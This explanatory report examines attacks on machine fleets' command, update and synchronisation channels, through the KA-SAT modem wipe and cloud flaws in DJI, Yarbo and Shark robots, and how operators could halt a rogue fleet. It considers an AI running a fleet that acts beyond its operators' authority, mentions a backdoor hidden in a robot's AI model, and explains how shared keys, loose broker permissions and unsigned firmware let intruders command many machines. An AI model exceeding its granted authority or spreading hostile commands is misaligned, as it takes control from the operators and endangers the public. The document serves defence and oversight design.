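# Attacks on the command, update and synchronisation channels of machine fleets, and what they show about stopping a rogue one

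## What a fleet's command, update and synchronisation channels do

A machine fleet is a group of robots, vehicles or drones of one kind that take orders or software from a common source. Examples include delivery robots, robotaxis, warehouse carriers and survey drones. No driver or pilot sits in the machine, so the operator controls it by messages sent over three channels. The command channel carries orders to a machine from an operator, a cloud service or another machine. Engineers use the update channel to build, approve, distribute and install new software. The synchronisation channel carries the signals machines use to share time, position or state so they can act together.

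An intruder who takes control of one of these channels may gain control of many machines at once. Anyone trying to halt a fleet that no longer obeys its operator also depends on these channels. Unless they catch the machines one by one, they must send a stop order over a channel, cut the channel, or rely on what the machines do without it.

### One order and one update

Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American company's annual report for 2025, puts its fleet at over 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots. When a customer orders on a platform such as Uber Eats or DoorDash, the platform sends a delivery request to a robot, which drives to the restaurant, waits for staff to load it and drives on to the customer. Remote supervisors, each able to oversee several deliveries at a time, watch the fleet over mobile links and video, and help a robot at a street crossing or when it cannot find its way. The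 command channel thus has at least two kinds of sender, the delivery platforms and the supervisors.

*Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) is a standard for mobile robots in factories and warehouses, which VDA, the German car industry's association, drew up with the country's machine builders. Under the standard, the control system sends each robot a route as a list of points and connecting stretches. It releases the first part for driving and marks the rest as only planned. The robot drives the released part and stops at its last point unless an extension arrives in time. Because wireless networks lose messages, the control system may not alter a stretch once it has released it, and must assume that the robot has already driven it. The control system can send a cancel order, but VDA calls the procedure "unreliable" because neither orders nor cancellations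 are guaranteed to arrive.

The robot also checks its orders, and rejects any that is malformed, starts too far from its present position, includes an action it cannot perform, or arrives while a different order is active. None of these checks tests whether the sender had the right to give the order. VDA leaves that protection to whoever configures the server between the sender and the robot.

Updates take a different path from orders. Serve Robotics frequently updates its robots' software to improve their AI models, and its depots recharge, maintain and, when necessary, upgrade the robots at night. An update can replace an application, a model or the firmware, which is the low-level software stored in a device to run its hardware. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes a drone's firmware as the layer that runs the flight-control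 algorithms and allows the drone to execute commands from the ground. New firmware can therefore change how a robot responds to every later order, while a single order determines only one trip. Someone with root access, which is full control over a device's operating system, can usually make the same kind of change without the update channel.

Models need the same care as firmware. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that run on large AI models, describes an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a small add-on file for such a model. The backdoor worked more reliably when it corrupted the model's structured commands than when it corrupted its written reasoning, because corruption in the commands carried through to the robot's movements.

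The synchronisation channel is less visible. For a delivery fleet, it includes satellite positioning and the status reports that the control system uses to keep two robots off the same stretch of route. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely solely on satellite positioning to follow a route, stay inside a permitted area and return home. Drones in a swarm may also steer by averages of their neighbours' reported positions.

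Commands can also depend on shared time. In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), an operator directs a distant industrial robot from a web browser, and each command carries a sequence number and a timestamp so that the receiver can discard old ones. With such a check, a robot whose clock is badly wrong could accept an old command or discard a valid stop order.

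### Direct links, brokers and broadcast

On a direct link, one sender transmits to one machine, as a handheld controller does to a drone. A broker is a server between the senders and the machines. Senders publish messages to named topics, and each machine subscribes to the topics that concern it. MQTT, the lightweight protocol that VDA's standard prescribes, works this way. A broadcast is a single transmission to every receiver in range, as in satellite navigation.

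A broker makes a large fleet manageable but also gives an intruder one place to attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a security test in which a single broker gave access to all 267 connected robot mowers of one make and made it possible to send commands to any of them. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) compares a broker with direct links for household devices. It finds that the reach of a compromised device depends largely on the permissions the broker enforces, so good configuration reduces the danger. If each direct link has its own key, a compromised key exposes only one device. That benefit shrinks if the installer reuses the key, and under either design an attack on the central controller could still do great damage.

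AI agents that coordinate machines through a broker have the same problem. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) found that, in a three-agent set-up, one compromised node could pose as any other agent, repeat old commands and publish directly to safety-critical topics. The trial was small, but the paper traces the weakness to MQTT itself, which was designed to transport messages rather than to provide secure command.

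A fleet can have the same weakness without a broker. ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, does not verify identities by default, and *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (2026) warns that anyone within wireless range can then inject commands. Security extensions exist, but they use computing time that small onboard computers can hardly spare.

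### Why encryption does not show who sent an order

Encryption hides the content of a message, but it does not provide authentication, which is the check that the message comes from someone entitled to send it. An intruder can record an encrypted order and send it again later without reading it. With some ciphers, a change to the encrypted text produces a matching change in the decrypted order, and the receiver cannot detect it. If every radio in a network shares one key, a message that decrypts properly proves only that the sender had the key.

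TETRA, a radio standard that police forces and some industrial operators use, has this gap. On its site TETRA:BURST, the security firm Midnight Blue described flaws that let attackers inject false messages whichever of the standard's ciphers a network used, unless the users had added their own end-to-end encryption. In August 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported, the firm added that the protocol has no message authentication. The Stack noted that injection works even if the network authenticates each radio when it logs on. Authenticating devices when they log on is therefore no substitute for authenticating each message. Critical Comms describes Midnight Blue's demonstration of the flaw with false remote-control traffic for industrial equipment.

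MAVLink, a common protocol between drones and their ground stations, can have the reverse combination. It sends messages in plain text, and its second version added optional signing without encryption, though Sharifi and colleagues find that few operators have adopted it. (Rout and Kumar cite MAVLink as providing both confidentiality and authentication, which is hard to reconcile with this more detailed account.) For a stop order, signing matters more than encryption, because a stranger who can send the order can do far more harm than one who can only read it.

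In basic authentication, the sender attaches a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the computation and compares the tags. If all the machines in a fleet share one key, a thief who extracts it from one robot can forge orders to the rest. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and the machines hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

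A signed software update carries a cryptographic proof of who approved it, and the machine checks the proof before installing the update. Sharifi and colleagues list two companion measures. Rollback protection blocks a return to older versions with known security flaws, and secure boot checks the firmware again at every start. Uptane, a standard for vehicle updates, goes further and divides the signing authority among several keys.

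A valid signature shows only which key was used, and the wrong person may hold that key. *SoK* cites a tampered ROS 2 software package that stole a robot's security credentials, which let forged control messages pass authentication.

### Four kinds of interference

An intruder's simplest attack is to silence a channel. Jamming drowns a radio signal so that the receiver cannot pick it out, and a failed server has much the same effect. Machines respond differently to the loss. A fail-stop machine is designed to halt when it loses a needed signal or component. Serve Robotics fits its robots with a mechanical brake that brings them to a complete stop after a power, electronic or computing failure, but this brake responds to faults inside the robot rather than to a lost link. Under VDA's standard, a robot that loses contact with the broker keeps its order, drives to the last released point and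 waits there, so the length of the released stretch determines how far it travels afterwards. Small drones hover, land or fly home, depending on their settings, but the flight home may fail if the jammer also blocks satellite positioning.

Forging messages takes more skill and gives more control. Spoofing means sending a false signal, such as a fake order or position, that the receiver accepts as real. Authentication is the main defence, but most civilian satellite signals lack it. A machine can also enforce its own limits. The industrial robot directed from a browser rejects any command that would take it outside its safeguarded space, whoever sent it, because its designers did not trust the operator's browser. Serve's robots are designed to brake instead of obeying a supervisor's command that would cause a collision.

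An intruder who seizes the server behind a channel doesn't have to forge orders, because they come from the right address and, if the server holds the signing keys, carry valid signatures. The machines have no basis for rejecting them. The damage then depends on how far the operator has practised fleet isolation, which means dividing the fleet and its networks so that one breach cannot reach every machine.

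An attacker who controls the update channel can replace a machine's own software, which changes the machine more deeply than an attack on the other channels. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a successful attack on updates can remove safety features and permanently manipulate a drone's behaviour. Even after the operator recovers the server and issues new keys, the deployed machines still run the altered software.

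### Stopping a fleet and taking it over

Access that is enough to stop a machine may be far from enough to drive it. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, shielded from outside signals. One, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive over-the-air (wireless) software updates. The other, a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, could, and Yutong also had access to its battery and power supply control system over the mobile network. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that the maker could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. Fortune (2025) made a stronger claim, that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off. According to Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off*, nobody could drive the bus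 remotely.

Yutong rejected the claims and said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). Its statement about steering and braking hardly conflicts with Ruter's finding, which concerned the power supply, but a bus would still stop if it lost power.

Halting a fleet can take less than steering it, which helps a defender. An intruder who wants to steer needs valid orders in the right format and a link that stays up, while a single accepted order or a cut power supply may be enough to halt the machines. Stopping can be dangerous, though, as when a bus loses drive in traffic. Defences can also remove a means of stopping the machines. Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to isolate because only one connection led to its critical functions, and the company began introducing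 ways to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. These measures would also delay an emergency stop sent by the maker.

### Rogue fleets and the share that stops

A rogue fleet is a fleet acting together against the will of its rightful operator. An outsider can hijack it by taking over a channel or a server. Someone with valid access, such as a dispatcher, can misuse that access by giving orders that go beyond what the company or the law permits. Or an AI that runs the fleet may direct it outside the authority its operators gave it. Rout and Kumar name the first two for drones, as a compromised machine and a malicious user, and find few ways to enforce a newly announced flight restriction in either case. These origins can also combine, as in work reviewed by *SoK* on robot teams controlled by language models, where an attacker compromised one robot and malicious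 instructions spread from it to the others.

Who can still give a stop order that the machines will accept depends on how the fleet went rogue. After a hijacking, the operator may have lost the keys. In a case of misuse, the people misusing the fleet are inside the company and hold the keys, and an outside authority may have none. An AI that manages the fleet may have both the operator's credentials and access to the update channel.

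Three shares measure how well a stop order works. Reach is the share of machines that receive it. Acceptance is the share of those that treat it as valid, and compliance the share of the accepting machines that carry it out. Multiplied together they give the result:

share stopped = reach × acceptance × compliance

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, 90% receive the order to stop, 95% of those accept it, and 98% of those that accept it obey. The share that stops is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.838, or about 838 robots. Of the other 162, 100 never receive the order, 45 reject it and about 17 accept it but keep moving.

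VDA's cancel order shows where such losses can arise in an ordinary fleet. The message may go missing. The cancellation fails if the message names a particular order and the robot is carrying out a different one. A robot that has accepted the cancellation must still finish any action its designers marked as impossible to interrupt.

Repeating the stop command helps with only some losses. If messages go missing at random, a second transmission raises reach from 90% to 99%, and about 922 robots stop. If the 100 unreached robots are in underground garages, the second transmission won't reach them either. A fail-stop design, which halts a robot when it loses its link, can stop them instead. If all 100 halt this way, the total stopped rises to about 938.

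Altered firmware can reduce compliance, the last term in the calculation. Suppose an intruder has installed software on all 1,000 robots that receives the stop order, confirms it and drives on. Compliance is then zero, and so is the product, however high reach and acceptance are. The operator's screen may still show 855 confirmations, because the altered software writes them, and only outside evidence, such as street cameras, would show that the robots are still moving. If the intruder has altered 300 robots, then even with perfect reach and acceptance about 686 stop and 314 keep going. To halt the 300 altered robots, the operator has to act on something their firmware does not control, such as the power supply.

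## The KA-SAT satellite modems: an attack through the management network, 2022

KA-SAT is a communications satellite that provides internet access across Europe and parts of the Middle East. Its customers' modems form a simple fleet of more than 100,000 devices that take commands and software from one operator. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers used the operator's management network to disable 40,000 to 45,000 of them. The modems were not run by an AI and could not move, but the attackers disabled many machines remotely and quickly, as a defender would want to do with a rogue fleet.

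### From one log-in to a mass wipe

The American company Viasat had bought KA-SAT in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground equipment. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks after the attack, traces the entry to a misconfigured VPN, a gateway through which staff log in to an internal network from outside. The attackers then moved through the management network to the segment staff use to run the service, and sent commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and the modems could not connect without that data.

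Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, gave a fuller account at a conference in 2023. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the attackers began trying to log in to a control centre in Turin on the afternoon of 23 February, and got in after several failures. They used one management server to find out how many modems were online. A few hours later they reached another server, which delivered software updates, and used it to send out a wiper, a program that erases a device's data. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that the attackers had a working credential, but Colaluca said Viasat still did not know how they got it. He ruled out default passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and the company had considered whether an insider was involved.

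The number of connected modems fell gradually until 04:15 UTC, then large numbers across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. KA-SAT served 110,000 to 120,000 modems at the time, and the attack disabled between 33% and 41% of them. In Ukraine, it affected most of the active modems, and several thousand customers lost service. Tens of thousands more lost service elsewhere in Europe. SecurityWeek reported that they included customers in France and Italy.

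A second attack overlapped with the wipe. From about 03:00 UTC, modems or attached equipment inside Ukraine flooded the network with traffic, and when staff forced those modems offline, others took over. At one point Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that had dropped off the network could not reconnect. After Viasat countered the flood, the attackers turned to keeping particular terminals offline. Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT incident & implications for distributed communication environments*, argues from circumstantial evidence that at least two teams were at work, possibly under one command, because the wipe came through the management network and the flood came from the customers' side.

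Western governments blamed Russia. The British cyber agency considered Russian responsibility "almost certain", according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia's malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) named the Russian military. US Secretary of State Blinken's *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022) said the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. Ukraine's forces relied on Viasat for command and control, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022), so the attack on a broadband service was also an attack on an army's command channel.

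### Weeks of repair

Viasat stabilised the network within days, but restoring the modems took far longer. It repaired some over the air. For the rest, it thought it quickest to send new ones, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors. If every new modem replaced a disabled one, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the disabled modems had been replaced by then. Viasat's report does not give the number that customers installed, so the actual share is uncertain. Thousands of the disabled modems never resumed operation.

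Viasat's statements appear to conflict on whether the modems could be repaired. The British government quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired", but Viasat wrote in its own report that a factory reset could fully restore them. These statements can both be true if the reset required physical access to the modem. Visiting each modem was slow to arrange because Viasat sold through distributors and rarely dealt with its end customers.

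Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), an independent analysis of two modems, one of them wiped, describes the modems' emergency function, a way to send new firmware to many of them in one broadcast when everything else has failed. The analysis leaves open whether this could have revived a wiped modem. It could have worked only if the modem still had the software that listens for the broadcast.

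### Valid command, hostile program

Viasat reported in March 2022 that the attackers had used "legitimate" commands, that the modem software had not been tampered with, and that there was no evidence the attackers had used the normal update process. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, two researchers at the security firm SentinelOne, doubted this account because ordinary commands seemed unlikely to do such damage on such a scale. In *AcidRain*, they examined a program that someone in Italy had uploaded to a public malware-scanning service on 15 March. The program works through the usual names for storage devices, overwrites or erases whatever it finds, and restarts the machine. They named it AcidRain and suggested that the attackers had pushed it to the modems through the management system.

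Viasat then confirmed to journalists that the attackers had used a legitimate management command to run this hostile program on the modems. The update server in Colaluca's later account is harder to reconcile with the company's first report, unless Viasat was excluding that server when it referred to "standard" update processes.

Reversemode found that the modems' firmware let the management server install and run a program without checking its signature, which probably explains why the modems carried out the attackers' commands. Reversemode does not claim that the attackers used this function, but it fits what Viasat confirmed. An enforced signature check would have blocked AcidRain unless the attackers also held a signing key.

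The accounts of how the attackers got in may be compatible. Slowik notes that the VPN required only one proof of identity, which may be what Viasat meant by a misconfiguration. The timing of the modem failures is less clear. One customer told Reversemode that his modem failed at around nine in the morning, central European time, about three hours after the mass drop-off that Viasat described. The flood could explain this late failure, but so could a wipe that lasted longer than Viasat reported.

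AcidRain contained little that was specific to Viasat's modems. In 2024 analysts found a variant, AcidPour, that can run on Linux devices with the x86 processors common in PCs. Slowik could not confirm that anyone had used it in an attack.

### The turbines that kept running

Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, lost its satellite link to 5,800 turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, by the company's own figures. In a statement carried by the industry site Evwind, Enercon said the turbines were in central Europe, though many reports place them all in Germany.

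The turbines switched to automatic mode and went on generating. Enercon's service staff could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, so a crew had to drive out to any turbine that had a fault. Grid operators kept their own access throughout and could still reduce the turbines' output if necessary.

Some press reports wrongly suggested that the turbines themselves had failed. pv magazine ran the headline *Satellite cyber attack paralyzes 11GW of German wind turbines* (2022), and The Record wrote of a "malfunction" of the turbines. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen pointed out early on that only remote monitoring and control had failed. Euronews (2022) reported that Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, expected no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had other communication links. Slowik cautions that this assessment may not cover turbines outside Germany.

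He also calls the outage brief, but Enercon took weeks to reconnect the turbines. By 22 March, 26 days after the attack, it had reconnected just over half of them, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. It passed 95% only around 19 April, after 54 days, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Crews replaced modems or moved wind farms to the mobile network. Many of the farms had no backup link.

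Disabling a machine's link therefore does not necessarily stop the machine. The attackers disabled the modem, but the turbine behind it kept running under its own controls. A warehouse robot that follows VDA's standard would have stopped at the end of its released route and waited, but a turbine has no such end point and turns for as long as there is wind and no fault. A defender who cuts a rogue fleet's link can count on halting only its fail-stop machines. The others keep working, and the defender can no longer see them or send them a stop order over that link. Someone could still intervene with the turbines because the grid operators had a separate path.

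### Fleet isolation, step by step

KA-SAT already had some fleet isolation. The attack stayed inside one consumer partition, and the government and mobility customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service. The practice consists of four measures, each of which slows a defender who has to reach every machine quickly.

The operator first separates the servers that command the machines from the office network and the internet, placing them behind a few gateways that require a second proof of identity besides a password. Further barriers inside the management network keep an account that reads the machines' status from reaching the server that installs software. KA-SAT's management network was separate from its customers' traffic, but one log-in gave the attackers most of the access they needed. A second proof of identity would probably have stopped an outsider with a stolen password,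 though not an insider. Colaluca conceded that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated the simpler part of the attack. In an emergency, the extra checks delay defenders by minutes. A failed gateway can also lock them out completely, so the operator needs a second entrance with equally strict checks.

The next option is to partition the fleet by customer or region, so that each group of machines has its own servers and its own credentials, which do not work in the other groups. Overly broad cloud permissions, the opposite arrangement, have exposed robot mowers. A regional partition around Ukraine would have protected the wind farms but not the Ukrainian military, the likely target. Partitioning by customer also requires the operator to know who its customers are, and Colaluca said that a large wind farm depended on the consumer service without Viasat's knowledge.

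Partitions multiply the defender's work. Suppose a fleet has 20 partitions and issuing a stop order takes five minutes in each. One engineer would need 100 minutes, while 20 engineers working in parallel would need five. A master account with access to all 20 partitions would be just as fast, but it would again let an intruder attack the whole fleet through a single account.

The third measure limits how many devices one command can affect, or one account can affect within a given time. Staged release of updates applies the same idea to new software. Slowik puts the deployment of AcidRain at three to four hours. A cap of 500 modems every ten minutes would have limited the wipe to between 9,000 and 12,000 modems in that time, provided that staff had then removed the attackers. The cap has to sit on a system that the management server cannot reconfigure, or an intruder on that server could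 lift it.

The same cap would also slow an operator trying to stop its own machines. A stop order would take about 15 hours to reach 45,000 machines, and half an hour to reach even a fleet of 2,000 delivery robots. Exempting every order that disables a device would have let the KA-SAT wipe through, because disabling the modems was the purpose of the attack. It would be safer to exempt only halts that the operator can reverse remotely, and never commands that write to a machine's memory. An intruder could still use this exemption to halt the fleet, but the operator could restart the machines without shipping 30,000 replacements.

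Two-person approval is the last of the four. A command that is destructive, or that would reach more than a set number of machines, waits until a second person confirms it with a separate credential on a separate device. This might have been the most effective measure against the wipe, because the known accounts describe one working credential being used to command a large number of modems. It fails if both approvals pass through a server that the intruder controls, or if the second person approves everything by habit. It also takes time. The mass drop-off began at 5:15 a.m. in Turin, when a second approver may well have been asleep. An operator who wants to be able to stop a fleet at any hour has to pay for two people on duty around the clock, or accept a delay while the second one wakes and reads the request.

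None of these measures would have prevented the flood of requests, since it came from customers' equipment and needed no access to the management servers. Partitions could at most have confined it. The requests continued for several weeks, and the attackers changed their method as Viasat's staff responded. A defender trying to stop a hijacked fleet could face the same resistance, with captured machines crowding the channel that carries the stop order. A cap or a set of partitions would then make the fleet harder to stop, because the order would have to get through many times instead of once.

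## Robot vacuums and mowers reached through their makers' clouds, 2026

The KA-SAT attackers had to get into the operator's management network before they could command its modems. In 2026 three people reached other owners' household robots without breaking into the maker's network, each starting from a single robot. Sammy Azdoufal did it with DJI's Romo vacuums, Andreas Makris with Yarbo's mowers, and a researcher who publishes as tokay0 with Shark vacuums. (Researchers have found cloud flaws in Unitree's walking robots too.) All three disclosed their findings, so their cases show what an attacker could have done but are little evidence of how often anyone did it. In 2024, though, hackers did take over Ecovacs vacuums and use them to chase pets and yell racist slurs, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them*.

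### Topics and permissions

A robot vacuum usually sits behind a home router that blocks incoming connections, so it opens a connection to its maker's broker. The owner's phone app connects to the same broker, so the app and vacuum can exchange messages when the owner is away from home. All three makers used MQTT, the protocol with named topics that VDA's standard also prescribes.

A vacuum might publish its battery level to one topic and subscribe to another for its orders, with its serial number in the name of both. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that, ideally, each device can use only its own topics. The broker needs two checks to enforce this. When a device connects, the broker authenticates it by a password, a token or a certificate, which is a file that ties the device's identity to a cryptographic key. The broker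 then authorises each request to subscribe or publish by checking whether the device's permissions cover that topic. If the maker omits authorisation, or writes a rule that covers every topic, any authenticated device can use the topics of all the others. One subscription can cover the whole fleet, because MQTT lets a client ask for many topics at once.

An intruder who can read every topic can watch the fleet, but needs write permission on the command topics to control it. Much of the press coverage of the Romo confused these two kinds of access.

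### DJI Romo: one token and about 7,000 vacuums

Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the private token that proved the vacuum was his. The servers accepted this token for roughly 7,000 other vacuums.

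On 10 February Azdoufal gave The Verge a live demonstration. Within nine minutes his laptop had listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, which showed what each robot was cleaning and which obstacles it had met. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and brought the total above 10,000 devices. A Verge journalist supplied the serial number of a Romo he had been reviewing. Using only that number, Azdoufal could see that the robot was in the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home.

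The evidence that Azdoufal could control the vacuums is weaker than the evidence that he could read their data. He said that he had tried remote control and live video with a friend. During the demonstration he opened the video feed of his own Romo without its PIN, but he could not drive the journalist's vacuum or use its camera, because DJI had already restricted that access. The Verge saw that he could read data from thousands of machines, but the claim that he could have steered them all is an inference from his own account and a very small test. Headlines such as Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* presented this inference as fact, and Sims's *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* added the power stations.

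DJI attributed the flaw to "a backend permission validation issue". By its account, staff found it in an internal review in late January, installed a patch on 8 February that missed some servers, and patched the rest on 10 February without owners having to do anything. About half an hour before Azdoufal showed thousands of robots still reporting to him, the company had told The Verge that the problem was solved. By the next morning he could not reach any of them, including his own. DJI said that nearly all the activity it had traced came from researchers testing their own devices, with a handful of possible exceptions. Azdoufal doubts that the company found the flaw by itself and says it left other flaws unfixed.

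Azdoufal also reported that he could read everything in clear text, and DJI replied that its robots had always encrypted their traffic to the server. Both can be right, because the encryption protects a message on its way to the broker, which decrypts it and passes it to every client with permission to read the topic. With no limits on which topics a client could read, anyone with a valid token could read the messages.

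### Yarbo: a shared password that came back with each update

Yarbo sells a tracked robot of about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) that can carry a mower, a snowblower or other attachments. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (2026), Hollister describes watching Makris take over two of them from Germany. The first was mowing a field in upstate New York. The second belonged to Matt Petach, a retired network architect in California, who had agreed to the test. Makris took control of it both while it was idle and while it was mowing. Hollister then lay down in its path, with the blades off and the robot in reverse, and it climbed onto his chest before Makris backed it away. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) wrongly reports that Makris was the one under the mower. Petach and another owner confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords Makris had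 pulled from their robots were real.

Makris was tracking more than 11,000 Yarbo robots worldwide, about 5,400 of them on a map of the United States and Europe. WFMD, an American radio station, reported a lower figure of roughly 6,000 affected robots. It is again an inference that he could have driven every one of them, but the evidence is stronger than in the Romo case because he had driven strangers' machines and every unit had the same root password.

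If an owner changed that password, the next firmware update restored the original. The remote log-in that used it was also hard to remove. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, the public vulnerability notice, describes an undocumented service with root privileges that the robot routinely restores at start-up. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, adds that the service survives a factory reset and that owners cannot switch it off in the settings. GCVE calls the access unauthenticated or weakly authenticated, whereas AHA! notes that an attacker needs a valid user name and password. The two descriptions differ little in practice because the whole fleet shares one password.

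Makris also says an intruder can release the mower's red emergency stop by remote command after someone has pressed it. Hollister does not describe a test of this. If Makris is right, the button only signals the software to stop the mower, and a bystander cannot rely on it against a hijacked one. A switch that cuts the current to the motors would stop the mower whatever the software did.

Yarbo first defended the remote log-in as a support feature. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* quotes the company telling Makris that the access let its engineers "provide timely and accurate solutions to mechanical or software concerns". Yarbo also assured him that his robot was secure and under his exclusive control. Makris had found no security contact at Yarbo and didn't expect it to fix the flaws without public pressure, so he published on 7 May without first giving it time to do so. Yarbo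 responded a day later with a 1,200-word plan. According to WFMD, it has since called the core findings accurate and begun to roll out fixes.

These repairs are harder than DJI's. Yarbo can correct the permissions on its servers, but the shared password is in the robots' software, so each one needs new firmware. A snowblower switched off in a garage for the summer will keep the old password until it next connects.

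### Shark: what 674,000 replies show

SharkNinja, the American company behind Shark vacuums, runs its broker on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which divides its cloud into regions. Tokay0 opened a Shark vacuum he had bought and copied its certificate, which SharkNinja had never restricted to that vacuum. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), he used the certificate to send a command through the cloud to a second vacuum, a different model he had bought as a target. He gained root access to the second vacuum and watched its camera feed while it drove around. An attacker needs physical access to one vacuum and can then remotely attack any vulnerable machine in the same region.

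Tokay0 tested the method only on vacuums he owned. The much larger numbers in the headlines come from watching the broker's traffic in one region for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816 (44%) sent a kind of reply that he takes as proof they run the software that carries out remote commands.

A serial number in the traffic shows that a device uses the broker. A reply shows, if tokay0 reads it correctly, that the device would act on a command. Hacking the device would still require sending it a command, which tokay0 did not do to anyone else's vacuum. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, writes that the devices responded to a "command probe", which would mean that tokay0 had queried strangers' machines. The Hacker News describes them as devices observed replying, which fits better with tokay0's statement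 that he tested only his own.

The count could also be too low. It covers one day and one region, and a vacuum that had no reason to reply that day would look the same as one without the command software. Tokay0 thinks the true number is higher, but Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes him as writing that the number of affected devices is difficult to estimate, and that finding out which ones carry a faulty certificate is even harder.

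Vacuums without the faulty certificates could still accept an attacker's commands. Tokay0's second vacuum had firmware several years newer than the first's and a correctly restricted certificate, which a thief could not have used to reach other machines. It still carried out the order that came from the first vacuum. He infers that SharkNinja corrected the certificates for newer vacuums but never replaced those on older ones. If so, the correction did not protect the newer vacuums, because an attacker needed only one old certificate to command them.

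Tokay0 sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March. By his account, the company told him in late April that it was reviewing the report, and in July it promised him a completion date that never came. He published on 13 July. According to Rogerson, SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July, one week after publication and 131 days after it was sent the details. The company then told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). These dates support Makris's view that publicity gets manufacturers to act, though SharkNinja may have been close to a fix anyway.

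The amount of work involved does not easily explain the delay. AWS's guidance is for the maker to replace the faulty rule in its own AWS account, and the new version takes effect at once for every certificate that uses it. Replacing the certificates themselves, as tokay0 recommended, takes longer.

### Permissions for each device

In all three cases, the remedy begins with giving each machine its own credential and tying its permissions to that credential. The maker installs a different certificate on each robot in the factory and records the matching serial number. On the broker, the maker writes a single rule for the fleet, with a blank for the serial number. When a robot connects, the broker fills in the blank from that robot's certificate. The robot can then read orders only from its own command topic and publish only to its own status topic. The owner's app receives permission for the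 robots registered to that owner. A thief who copies one robot's certificate can pose as that robot but can't command the others.

AWS's broker supports such rules, and the company's audit service rates a rule that covers every device as a critical fault. AWS warns that an attacker with a certificate under a rule that broad can alter the state records and "jobs" (remote operations such as software updates) of the whole fleet. A loose rule on the command channel can therefore expose the update channel too.

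The maker must still be able to command every robot so that it can halt the fleet in an emergency. Per-device permissions remove this power from the robots and their owners' apps and leave it with a few of the maker's servers. A hijacked robot, or an AI agent that has gained control of one, therefore cannot give orders to the rest. Unlike a cap on the number of machines per command, per-device permissions do not slow the maker's own stop order. But an intruder who captures one of the maker's servers can command the whole fleet, so those servers need the network separation described for KA-SAT.

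A maker with an intact broker can send a stop order to every connected robot within seconds. Offline robots miss the order unless the broker stores it until they reconnect. Shutting down the broker would stop much less, because a robot such as a Shark vacuum can still clean without Wi-Fi, though it loses its app, schedule and maps. Enercon's turbines similarly kept turning without their satellite link. No rule on the broker helps against an intruder who already has root access to the robots, as Makris had.

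### The dispute over the makers' access

Manufacturers have reasons to keep remote access to the machines they have sold. Yarbo's engineers used theirs for diagnostics and upgrades, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. A machine that nobody can update also stays vulnerable. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "Internet of Things"*, reports an attack in France in which hackers took over supermarket refrigerators and heated some of them, to 50°C according to one chain. Danfoss said the refrigerators were older models whose security software could not be updated. Schneier adds that devices that can be updated are probably vulnerable too.

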